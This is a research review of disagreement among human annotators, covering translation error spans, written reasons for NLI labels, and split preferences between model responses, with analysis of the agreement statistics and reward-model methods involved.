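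The researchers also added the parts of the method one at a time, which shows how much of the improvement depends on exact spans. For German, fine-tuning on everything gave a MetricX score of 3.57, where lower is better. Leaving out the marked words lowered the score to 3.49, penalizing them lowered it to 3.33, and ignoring everything after the first error lowered it to 2.94. About 60% of the improvement came from the last step, which depends on where the first error starts and not on where any error ends. For Chinese, most of the improvement came from leaving out the marked words, and none came from the last step. Penalizing the marked words accounted for about a quarter of the improvement in German and a fifth in Chinese. These results are encouraging for anyone whose annotators can't agree on boundaries, though Zhang and colleagues did not vary the quality of the marks.

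No people judged the trained models' translations. MetricX was trained on the same WMT20 and WMT21 annotations as the models, so its scores may reflect the annotators' habits. COMET was not trained on those annotations, and Training with Annotations also ranked first on it for German.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was no substitute for human annotators. The researchers had it mark errors in their own model's output, with human marks on other translations of the same text as examples, and it reached a character F1 of only 0.19 against professional annotators. Its precision was 0.14, so most of the text it marked was text the professionals had not marked. Two professionals might also not agree very well, so a fair test of how much noise the method can tolerate would use only human marks. Several people annotated each WMT23 translation, so a researcher could train a separate model on each annotator's marks,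 train another on marks revised by a second annotator, and then have people compare the models' translations.

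## Written reasons: same label, different explanation

Translators who mark errors record where each one is and how serious it is, but rarely write down their reasoning. Researchers have studied written reasons most closely in natural language inference (NLI). In this task, annotators read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and assume the premise is true. They label the pair as entailment if the hypothesis follows, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open.

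Most of the evidence below comes from three English datasets. For e-SNLI, crowdworkers highlighted words and wrote reasons for labels that other people had already chosen (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Agree, Disagree, Explain*). In LiveNLI (122 items with at least ten annotators each) and VariErr (500 items with four), annotators explained their own labels as they chose them. These annotators' reasons are better evidence of why annotators disagree, because someone explaining another person's label may give a good justification that the other person never thought of.

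The rates of agreement in NLI probably won't carry over to feedback on model responses. An NLI item is a sentence or two with three possible labels, whereas a response may run to several paragraphs, contain dozens of faults and please one reader more than another. The methods should carry over better, especially asking annotators to review each other's reasons. The warning that annotators can agree on a label for different reasons should also carry over better, since a preference between two long responses combines many more considerations than an NLI label does.

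### Several reasons for one label

*LITEX* (2025) sorts reasons into eight categories. Six cover reasons based only on the text, such as a similarity in meaning between two words, a logical conflict, or information missing from the premise. The other two cover reasons that draw on outside knowledge, either facts or expectations about how people and things behave. A trained annotator categorized the reasons for 1,002 e-SNLI items, each with three reasons for the same label. In 61.2% of the items, the reasons fell into more than one category. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral.

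Sorting mistakes explain some, but not most, of this variety. On a separate set of 201 reasons, two annotators chose the same category 89.1% of the time (a kappa of 0.86). If each annotator independently made mistakes about 5.6% of the time, three reasons that belonged in one category would have a 16% chance of being sorted into more than one. After correcting for these mistakes, about 54% of the items would still have reasons of more than one kind.

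Hong and colleagues then applied the categories to LiveNLI and VariErr. Even when all four annotators chose the same label, 24% of the pairs of reasons in VariErr and 38% in LiveNLI belonged to different categories. Part of the difference is personal habit. One LiveNLI annotator relied on expectations about the world in 54% of her reasons, while three others did so in 16% to 26%. A model trained to write critiques using one person's reasons would probably learn that person's habits as well.

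One person can also give different reasons for the same label. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used 225 NLI items whose premises were photo captions and whose original label was neutral. The same five people judged each hypothesis twice, first against the caption and later against the photograph. The amount or composition of the disagreement changed in 170 items. For these items, the researchers compared the two reasons each person gave, 850 pairs in all.

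| What the annotator did when the photograph replaced the caption | Pairs of reasons |
|---|---|
| Changed both label and reason | 414 |
| Kept both | 234 |
| Kept the label but changed the reason | 157 |
| Other or unclear | 45 |

Among annotators who kept their label and whose reasons were clear enough to compare, 40% changed their reason. For example, an annotator might read the caption "A man sits on a bench" and label "The man is waiting for a bus" neutral because the caption doesn't say what he is doing. She then sees the photograph, which shows the man asleep beside a bus stop. She may still choose neutral, but now because he could be waiting for a bus or just resting.

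This shows that an unchanged label is weak evidence of an unchanged judgment. If an annotator prefers response A to response B before and after an edit, the preference record alone can't show whether the edit changed what she values in A. A different explanation doesn't show that the annotator's reasoning is unstable, because she has seen new evidence. The 40% comes only from items where the pattern of disagreement changed, so the rate may differ on other items.

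The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was about 5.4 on unanimous items and 4.7 to 4.8 on items that split three to two. Annotators were therefore fairly sure of their answers even when they disagreed. This fits label variation better than guessing, though people can also be confident about a misreading.

### Marking the words after fixing the reason

In one e-SNLI example, two annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but gave different reasons. One wrote that people don't usually wear them together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. *LITEX* also tested whether people who start from the same reason mark the same words.

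Two annotators received the labels and written reasons for 201 e-SNLI items and highlighted the words that supported each reason. Their highlights had an average intersection over union of 0.889 with each other, which corresponds to an F1 of about 0.94. Their agreement with the original e-SNLI highlights was lower, averaging 0.659 for one annotator and 0.712 for the other.

The high figure suggests that much of the usual disagreement about spans comes from reviewers choosing different points to make. If one reviewer writes "the date is wrong", a second reviewer who reads that will find the date and mark it. The two can then disagree only about whether to include the month or the word before the date.

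The two lower figures suggest that a shared reason is not enough to produce high agreement. The crowdworkers who made the original highlights had written the reasons themselves, so all three sets of highlights were based on the same reasons. Yet the new annotators' agreement with the originals was around 20 points lower than their agreement with each other. The gap probably comes from different conventions about how much to highlight. The new annotators worked for the same researchers under the same instructions, while the crowdworkers had followed other instructions years earlier.

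Nobody in the test highlighted words without seeing the reason, so we don't know how much fixing the reason first helps. The sentences were also short, averaging 14 words in the premise and 7 in the hypothesis, which makes overlap easier. A proper test would use annotators with the same training, give the reason to only half of them, and include long responses.

Giving annotators a fixed reason, if it helps, should help more for some complaints than for others. "The date is wrong" points to particular words, but "too wordy" could apply to half a response, and a complaint about missing information may not point to any words at all. In e-SNLI, people who wrote that the premise didn't mention something highlighted very little of the premise. Giving an annotator a colleague's reason also hides whether she would have objected on her own. Letting her reject the reason before she marks anything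 would recover part of that information.

A further experiment in *LITEX* suggests that readers can infer little about an annotator's reason from the highlights. GPT-4o wrote reasons for e-SNLI labels, and the researchers measured how close these were in meaning to human reasons. The average similarity was 0.556 when the prompt contained only the sentences and the label, and 0.549 when it also contained the human highlights. It rose to 0.608 when the prompt contained the list of eight categories. That prompt also included an example reason for each category, so the model may have picked up the style of the human reasons as well as their content.

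### Similar wording is weak evidence of a shared reason

If spans don't reveal whether two annotators had the same reason, an alternative is to compare the reasons as texts. Hong and colleagues did this with a language model that represents each reason as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They grouped the items by how the four annotators' labels had split, then compared each group's text similarity with its share of pairs of reasons in the same category.

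| Split of labels | VariErr, same category | VariErr, text similarity | LiveNLI, same category | LiveNLI, text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 3–1 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 2–2 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2–1–1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

In VariErr, agreement on categories falls from 0.76 to 0.50 as agreement on labels falls, while text similarity drops by only 0.05. The pattern is much weaker in LiveNLI, and the bottom VariErr row is based on only about 12 items. The category figures are raw agreement, not corrected for chance. Given VariErr's overall mix of categories, two reasons picked at random would match about 23% of the time.

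Part of the fall in VariErr occurs because the categories overlap with the labels. Annotators who say that the premise doesn't mention something nearly always choose neutral, so two people with different labels are unlikely to both give that reason. The figures therefore don't show that different reasoning caused the different labels.

One item in both datasets shows why text similarity changes so little. In the premise, an author began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency. The hypothesis is that these hunches weren't realistic. A VariErr annotator chose neutral because it was unclear whether the hunches were realistic. A LiveNLI annotator chose contradiction because the text didn't state that the hunches were unrealistic. These two made nearly the same observation but disagreed about whether an unstated claim counts as open or false. Another LiveNLI annotator also chose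 contradiction, but because someone planning to write about a subject probably knows enough to have realistic opinions.

Any measure based on wording will score these three reasons as fairly similar, because they all discuss whether an author's ideas were realistic. It will also tend to place the first two closest together, even though their labels differ. That pairing is correct for comparing observations but misleading for predicting labels.

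Sorting reasons into categories and measuring agreement on the categories seems more useful. Two annotators who sorted 100 reasons from each dataset reached a kappa of 0.83 on LiveNLI and 0.79 on VariErr. Feedback on responses would need a different list of categories, distinct enough that two people would put "this sentence adds nothing" in the same one.

### Asking annotators to judge each reason

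Categories show whether reasons differ, but not whether they make sense. *VariErr NLI* had annotators judge this as well. Four annotators, three of them master's students in computational linguistics and one a member of the research team, labelled 500 items. They could choose more than one label per item and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 label-reason pairs. At least a month later, each annotator judged all the pairs, including her own, on whether the reason made sense for the label, without seeing who had written them. This produced 7,732 judgments.

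The annotators wrote these reasons themselves, although Hong and colleagues at one point describe them as model-generated. This matters because the method relies on people deciding whether they still agree with what they wrote.

One premise is that newspaper preprints (advertising inserts) might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and its hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Columns 1 to 4 show each annotator's later judgment.

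| Author and label | Reason, in short | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, neutral | The text gives only the lowest price | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2, contradiction | It is 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3, neutral | The text doesn't give a maximum | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4, entailment | $5 for a piece of newspaper | no | no | no | no |

In the first round, the four annotators chose three different labels and appeared to disagree about the meaning of a sentence. After the second round, all four accept neutral, and annotators 2 and 4 have withdrawn their own labels. The researchers count a label as an annotation error if nobody who chose it still endorses their reason for it. Contradiction and entailment are therefore both errors here, even though two other annotators found the reason for contradiction acceptable.

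Sometimes the reason shows that the annotator made a mistake. For a sentence about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator chose both contradiction and entailment, and explained the entailment by writing that the speaker doesn't understand. The item has no speaker, so she may have had another item in mind. All four annotators, including her, rejected the reason.

Other disagreements turned out to be omissions. In one premise, Tommy brings a picture down "with terrific force on his head", and the hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his own head. Three annotators chose entailment, and one of them also chose neutral because "his" could refer to someone else. The other two endorsed neutral when they read her reason. The study of liked and disliked passages attributed its low agreement to omission without this kind of test.

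Over the whole dataset, annotators endorsed 88.6% of their own reasons, and 82.8% of reasons were endorsed by at least two of the other three annotators. The researchers calculated alpha on the labels, using the MASI distance because an annotator could choose several labels.

| Labels included | Label-reason pairs | Different labels per item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
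| Endorsed by the author | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Endorsed by colleagues | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Alpha was low at the start partly because every item came from a collection of sentence pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed on. The error rate in ordinary NLI data may therefore be different.

The paper also reports that annotators identified their own errors in 188 items (37.6%). This figure seems to count every item with a reason that its author no longer endorsed, because the stricter definition gives only 129 erroneous labels, which can affect at most 129 items (25.8%).

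### How much of the rise in agreement is built in

Removing labels at random would leave alpha roughly unchanged, so the increase from 0.35 to 0.69 means that annotators mostly rejected labels that conflicted with other labels. But the colleague rule encourages this whether or not the rejected labels are wrong.

In the extreme case, where each judge endorsed only labels she had chosen and everyone had chosen one label per item, a label would survive only if at least three of the four annotators had chosen it. All the surviving labels on an item would then match, and alpha would be 1 even though the second round had added no information. On the 304 items in Hong and colleagues' breakdown of VariErr, this rule would keep 65% of labels. The real judges endorsed 82.8% of reasons across the full dataset, and alpha rose only to 0.69, so they must have accepted many labels they had not chosen. This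 is better evidence that labels vary than the rise in alpha is that they are accurate.

The colleague rule also gives odd results when votes are tied. In one item, the premise is that students of human misery can "savor" its sadness, and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted by it. Annotators 1 and 3 both chose neutral, for almost the same reason. In the second round, annotators 1 and 2 rejected both reasons, and annotators 3 and 4 accepted both. Only annotator 1's reason counts as endorsed by colleagues, because the rule excludes the author's own vote. That leaves annotator 1's reason with two votes in favour and one against, and annotator 3's with one in favour and two against.

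The same item shows how reading other people's reasons may change someone's mind. Annotator 1 rejected her own neutral label and accepted annotator 2's argument that savouring something implies delight. She may have recognized a mistake, or her colleague may have talked her into a reading she would not otherwise hold. Judges could also see how many reasons supported each label, so some may have conformed by dropping a label that only they had chosen, even without knowing who wrote the other reasons.

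Translators in *MQM Re-Annotation* who reviewed their own marks deleted 10–11% of them without seeing anyone else's. The VariErr annotators did not endorse 11.4% of their own reasons. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the similar rates suggest that many of these rejections would have happened without persuasion from other annotators' reasons. A direct test would show annotators only their own reasons for half of the items and everyone's for the other half. It should also include invented bad reasons, as *MQM Re-Annotation* did with marks, since VariErr had none.

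A fairer calculation would compare the full sets of labels that each annotator accepted in the second round, which can contain more or fewer labels than she first gave. For the newspaper item, the original labels have an average MASI distance of 0.83. Deleting the labels that the annotators who gave them later rejected leaves two matching neutral labels and a distance of 0, as if the annotators had never disagreed. Comparing the accepted sets gives 0.44, because everyone accepts neutral but two annotators also accept contradiction. Researchers could do this for all 500 items using the published judgments.

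The wording of the question adds another difficulty. Annotators 3 and 4 accepted reasons for both neutral and contradiction, but they may have meant only that they understood each reason, not that they believed its conclusion. Annotators did not endorse 61 of their own reasons for neutral, but their colleagues endorsed 35 of these, which suggests that the distinction matters.

### Errors and minority views in training data

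Developers have to decide whether to delete unusual labels before training. If one annotator in four chooses the label "contradiction", a model trained on all four labels learns to give that label a probability of about 25%. This is reasonable if her reading is valid, but harmful if she clicked the wrong button.

VariErr tested several ways of ranking the 878 different labels so that likely errors came first. Errors made up 14.7% of all the labels. Among the 100 ranked most suspicious, they made up 42% when the ranking used only the number of annotators who had chosen each label, 47% when it used colleagues' judgments, and 46% when it used GPT-4's ratings of the reasons.

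All three methods are much better than chance, but deleting the 100 labels with the least support would have removed 42 errors and 58 labels that their annotators still endorsed. Nearly all of the 58 came from items with more than one valid label, so the valid labels lost would mostly have been minority views. Such a ranking seems better used to choose which labels people should review. Newer models can probably rate reasons better than GPT-4 did, though any method that treats rare labels as suspicious will have some trouble with valid minority readings.

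A hundred crowdworkers were less useful for finding errors than the four trained annotators. Ranking labels by how many of the crowdworkers had chosen them put 35 errors in the top 100, compared with 42 when the ranking used the four annotators. The best ranking combined the four annotators' count with the training history of a small classifier, on the theory that a model is slow to learn a mistaken label. Its average precision, which is higher when errors are nearer the top, was 50.4%, compared with 46.5% for colleagues' judgments and 40.8% for the four annotators' count alone.

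The first round took each annotator 26 hours, and the second took about 15, or roughly 28 seconds per judgment. That is little time for a short sentence, but a long response would take longer. Nobody has yet compared a language model trained on only the endorsed reasons with one trained on all of them, so it is unknown whether the second round would improve the trained model.

### Strict judges and different readings

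The error rate in VariErr also depends on how strict the annotators were as judges. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the data with methods from survey research and psychology, where researchers have long separated what they want to measure from the errors people make in reporting it. In their framework, a label can go wrong because the item is difficult, because the annotator has a lasting tendency such as a preference for neutral, or because of a temporary lapse. They also allow each annotator her own correct answer:

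$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

$\mu_j$ is the shared reading of item $j$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s lasting difference from that reading. In this report's terms, $\delta_{ij}$ is label variation, and the other sources produce annotation errors.

Chew and colleagues first treated a label as wrong if the annotator who gave it later rejected her reason for it. Error rates differed widely between annotators but hardly at all between items. According to the fitted model, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of her own reasons, one a standard deviation stricter rejects 21%, and one a standard deviation more lenient rejects 2%. The researchers concluded that disagreement in VariErr comes mainly from stable differences between annotators, and that more or better data might not resolve it.

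But in this first model the author and the judge are the same person. An annotator who writes poor reasons and one who judges harshly would both reject many of their own. A second model in the same paper separates the two by using everyone's judgments of everyone's reasons:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + u_{\text{author}} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{item}} + u_{\text{author, judge}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that a judge endorses a reason, and each $u$ shifts it up or down for a particular author, judge, item or combination of author and judge. The table shows how much each of these varies.

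| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Combination of author and judge | 0.23 |
| Author | 0.02 |

The four annotators wrote reasons that were about equally acceptable, but they differed a lot in how many they accepted as judges. A typical judge endorses about 90% of reasons on a typical item, a strict one 76% and a lenient one 97%. On the item about Tommy's head, annotator 4 rejected all five reasons, including the one she wrote. The large differences between annotators in the first model are therefore probably differences in strictness. This also affects the main results of *VariErr NLI*, because four people who were more lenient could have written the same reasons and reported fewer errors.

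Chew and colleagues read the results as support for individual truths over a single shared one, but the results don't meet their own criterion for that conclusion. It requires the variances for author and for the combination of author and judge to be much larger than the variance for item. Those two variances are 0.02 and 0.23, while the item variance is 0.94. Some of the 0.23 may also come from people favouring their own reasons, since the annotator is judging her own reasons in 4 of the 16 combinations. The researchers acknowledge that two people may agree unusually often because they share a shortcut or had the same training, and that such agreement doesn't prove that several readings are valid.

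They also found that the odds of receiving a label that differed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others. This is close to circular, because they call an item ambiguous if the annotators endorsed more than one label for it, and at least one of those labels must differ from the consensus.

Neither model estimates $\delta_{ij}$ directly. If annotator 2 has her own reading of the sentence about savouring misery, she will endorse the reasons that fit it and reject the rest, but only on that item. Neither her average strictness nor her general tendency to agree with annotator 1 captures this. The second model would need another term for each combination of judge and item, with separate values for the different labels. VariErr may hold enough data to estimate this term roughly, since each annotator judged nearly four reasons per item. However, four judges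 are too few to show how much strictness varies among annotators.

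## Why annotators prefer different responses

A preference record usually shows which of two responses an annotator chose, but not why. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of responses on which annotators disagreed, and traced most of the disagreements to vague requests and differences in taste. This finding challenges developers' common practice of taking a majority vote and treating the losing side as noise.

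### How often annotators split

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets and released the individual votes, which had previously been available only in combined form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They chose a response or a tie, and recorded whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers turned these scores into preferences, counting a difference of one point as slight and anything larger as significant.

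A pair of responses is diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. In 74 of 500 test pairs in MultiPref and 69 of 576 in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

The share of pairs on which annotators split can't show whether they want different things, because mistakes also cause splits. If all annotators preferred the same response in every pair, but each had a 10% chance of clicking the wrong button, four annotators would split on 34% of pairs ($1 - 0.9^4 - 0.1^4$) and three would split on 27%.

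Chance-corrected agreement is more informative. The researchers report quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Kappa compares how often two annotators give each pair of scores with how often that pair would occur by chance. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. If annotators disagreed only because they clicked the wrong response 10% of the time, and each side won half the time, kappa would be 0.64. Slips therefore can't explain most of the disagreement, though near-random choices between equally good responses might.

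### Ten causes in four classes

Zhang and colleagues built their list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to about 160%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Several valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
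| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or mistaken output | 14% | 24% |

In one underspecified prompt, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model described itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it showed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable interpretations of the request, but a user who wanted one would have little use for the other.

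In one example of a difference in style, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Length was the most common cause in both datasets. Scores from the original HelpSteer2 project also suggest that people judge length differently. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* a weighted kappa of 0.548 for how wordy a response is and 0.793 for how correct it is, even after removing much of the disagreement. Part of the gap is because the wordiness scores were closer together, which lowers kappa.

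In one refusal case, the prompt was a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejected the idea and the other offered suggestions. Such cases are much rarer in HelpSteer2, probably because of its prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection designed to test whether models avoid harm, whereas HelpSteer2 annotators had instructions to flag unsafe content.

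The abstract of the 2024 version calls the fourth class "annotation errors", but the class mostly covers errors in the responses. In one example, a user asked for an efficient algorithm to find a generator of a group of integers. One response named Pollard's rho, which factors numbers, and the other named the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither finds a generator on its own. An annotator may overlook such a mistake, but two annotators who both see it may reasonably disagree about how much it matters. The 14% and 24% therefore don't estimate how often annotators made invalid choices.

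Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences influence more than 75% of the disagreements. The categories are fairly reliable. Three of the researchers categorized 50 further pairs from each dataset, and their alpha with the MASI distance was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. But they were inferring why other people had disagreed, and two responses often differ in length even when length did not affect the vote. Categorizing pairs on which annotators agreed would be a useful check. If 38% of those also differed noticeably in length, the figure for diverging pairs would be weak evidence that length caused the disagreements.

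### What a reward model learns from a split vote

Suppose all four annotators prefer response A on one pair, and three of four prefer A on another. A majority vote records both results as "A beats B". The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, so training pushes the scores apart equally hard in both cases. A two-to-two vote becomes a tie, which developers usually leave out of the training data.

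Pooling the votes keeps more information because each vote becomes a separate training example. As in the earlier example of seven annotators in ten, the three-to-one pair then has a modest best-fitting gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. For the unanimous pair, a larger gap always lowers the loss. A model trained on pooled votes could learn this difference for pairs it has seen, but for a new pair it has to recognize from the text that people will disagree. If it can't, it will give pairs similar gaps whether or not annotators agree on them.

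A second limitation is that the model gives each response only one number, which more data won't change. The best gap between the scores of responses A and B is zero if everyone finds them equally good, but also if half the annotators love A and hate B and the other half feel the opposite.

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset. The table shows the average probability that a model gave to whichever response it scored higher, where 0.5 means no preference.

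| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority vote | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority vote | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Agreed tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Diverging | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

On MultiPref, the models were as confident about diverging pairs as about agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, they were slightly less confident about diverging pairs. Pooling the votes lowered confidence everywhere but did little to distinguish diverging pairs from agreed ones.

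The model's limited ability explains some of this. A model that predicted people's votes well would give agreed preferences a probability close to 1, but the MultiPref model trained on all votes gave them only 0.67. Nearly all of its predictions were uncertain, and a larger model with more data might separate the groups better.

### Rewards with a spread

The researchers' alternative is to predict a range of rewards for each response, described by a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The difference between two responses then follows a normal distribution:

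$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

An annotator who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other, and the correlation $\rho$ accounts for this. In training, $\rho$ depends on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

The model then divides this distribution into labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 as a significant preference for A. The limits for B are the same but negative. Training brings the predicted share of each label closer to the share of annotators who chose it.

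Suppose two responses have the same mean reward. If the difference in reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties, 17% slight preferences for each response and 23% significant preferences for each. In both cases, a Bradley-Terry model would predict that each response is preferred half the time.

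For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier that predicts how many annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

They tested how well each model predicted individual votes and how well it identified diverging pairs. They measured the second with AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen one on which annotators agreed, where guessing would score 0.5.

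| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, AUROC | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority vote | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Classifier of scores | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model identifies diverging pairs better than the Bradley-Terry models do, with no loss of accuracy, but its AUROC of 0.615 is low. If the divisiveness scores of diverging and agreed pairs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught a third of the diverging pairs would also catch a fifth of the agreed ones. A developer who deleted every flagged pair would lose many good examples. The model also predicts only whether people will disagree, not which users will prefer which response.

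### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model instead of people to compare responses. Zhang and colleagues gave such a judge the MultiPref test pairs, using a standard prompt that allows ties. It chose a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators preferred different responses and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed on a preference. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

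The researchers think a judge should rate diverging pairs as ties. That is debatable when the vote is three to one, because a judge that picks the majority's choice correctly predicts what most people want. The stronger objection to these judges is that they favour particular policies on questions where people disagree. In diverging MultiPref pairs where one response complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For ambiguous prompts, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that answered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked what the user meant.

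These preferences can affect published benchmarks. The researchers used their classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, and checked them by hand. In 21 of the 50, some models had complied and others had refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred compliance. In six others, a model had asked for clarification, and in five of those it lost. A model deliberately trained to refuse or ask for clarification in such cases would therefore get a lower score. The judges were models from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

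### Published agreement rates

Agreement rates from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, because much weaker models wrote the responses. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) reports 72% raw agreement between labellers on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020. Researchers on the Stiennon project agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on 95% after discussion. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports 63% raw agreement between researchers and crowdworkers on the conversations that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022.

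Three newer sources give much higher figures. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected direct preferences for the HelpSteer2 responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used over 6,400 annotators to extend the method to over 40,000 pairs, including pairs in science, programming and 13 languages besides English. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, includes a human check of 300 samples. The table also includes two 2025 studies, described below, that collected new votes on Anthropic's conversations.

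| Dataset | Year | Agreement | Measure | Split pairs removed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary comparisons | 2020 | 72% | raw | no |
| Anthropic conversations | 2022 | 63% | raw | no |
| MultiPref | 2024 | 0.27 | weighted kappa | no |
| HelpSteer2, preferences from scores | 2024 | 0.39 | weighted kappa | no |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 0.49 | weighted kappa | no |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 0.88 | weighted kappa | yes |
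| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 0.89 | weighted kappa | yes |
| TaP | 2025 | nearly 80% | raw | no |
| 720 Anthropic items | 2025 | 59%, or 0.40 | raw, or weighted kappa | no |
| PreferRead (1,000 Anthropic items) | 2025 | 0.25 | alpha | no |

If annotators must choose one of two responses and choose each side half the time, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1. The older rates of 63% and 72% then correspond to 0.26 and 0.44, and 80% to 0.60. Apart from the filtered datasets, these figures cover about the same range as the newer ones, including the 0.47 for choices between whole responses in CH-Wang's study. Weighted kappa isn't strictly comparable, because it also depends on how strongly annotators expressed their preferences.

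The values of 0.88 and 0.89 mostly reflect filtering. Annotators in the HelpSteer2-Preference project scored each pair of responses from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three most similar scores for each pair and removed the pair if those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. They then removed pairs whose average score rounded to zero (for example, scores of −1, −1 and 1), which raised kappa to 0.878.

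Random scores would do almost as well on the same test. If three annotators each chose among the six scores by rolling a die, the two-point rule would keep 28% of pairs, and weighted kappa on those pairs would be about 0.83. The real annotators were clearly not guessing, since the rule removed only 10% of their pairs, but the raw figure of 0.489 is a much better measure of how far they agreed.

### Does the procedure change agreement?

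In a study by Gooding and colleagues, six trained annotators agreed less after they were able to highlight words as they read, contrary to the idea that highlighting would increase agreement. They had used a plain interface for six months to pick the best of five summaries. The new interface let them highlight a word wherever it appeared in the article and the summaries. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46 (the pairwise values in the paper average 0.57 and 0.44).

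The task changed along with the highlighting, so the result doesn't show that highlighting does harm. Annotators now ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked. They were also new to the interface, and kappa had recovered to 0.52 by the last 100 annotations. All six annotators called the tool useful, but one never highlighted anything and another highlighted 509 words. A fair test would vary only the highlighting.

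In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found that students agreed about as much when they scored two responses separately as when they compared them directly, although researchers often assume that direct comparison produces more agreement. The 33 computer science students did both tasks at different times on 720 items from Anthropic's conversations, with two students on each item. Weighted kappa for the preferred response was 0.40 when students chose directly and 0.38 when the researchers inferred the preference from separate scores. With direct choices, the two students gave exactly the same answer slightly more often (59% against 54%), but they also preferred opposite responses slightly more often (19% against 14%). Both figures were lower with separate scores because there were more cases where one student preferred a response and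 the other rated the two equally.

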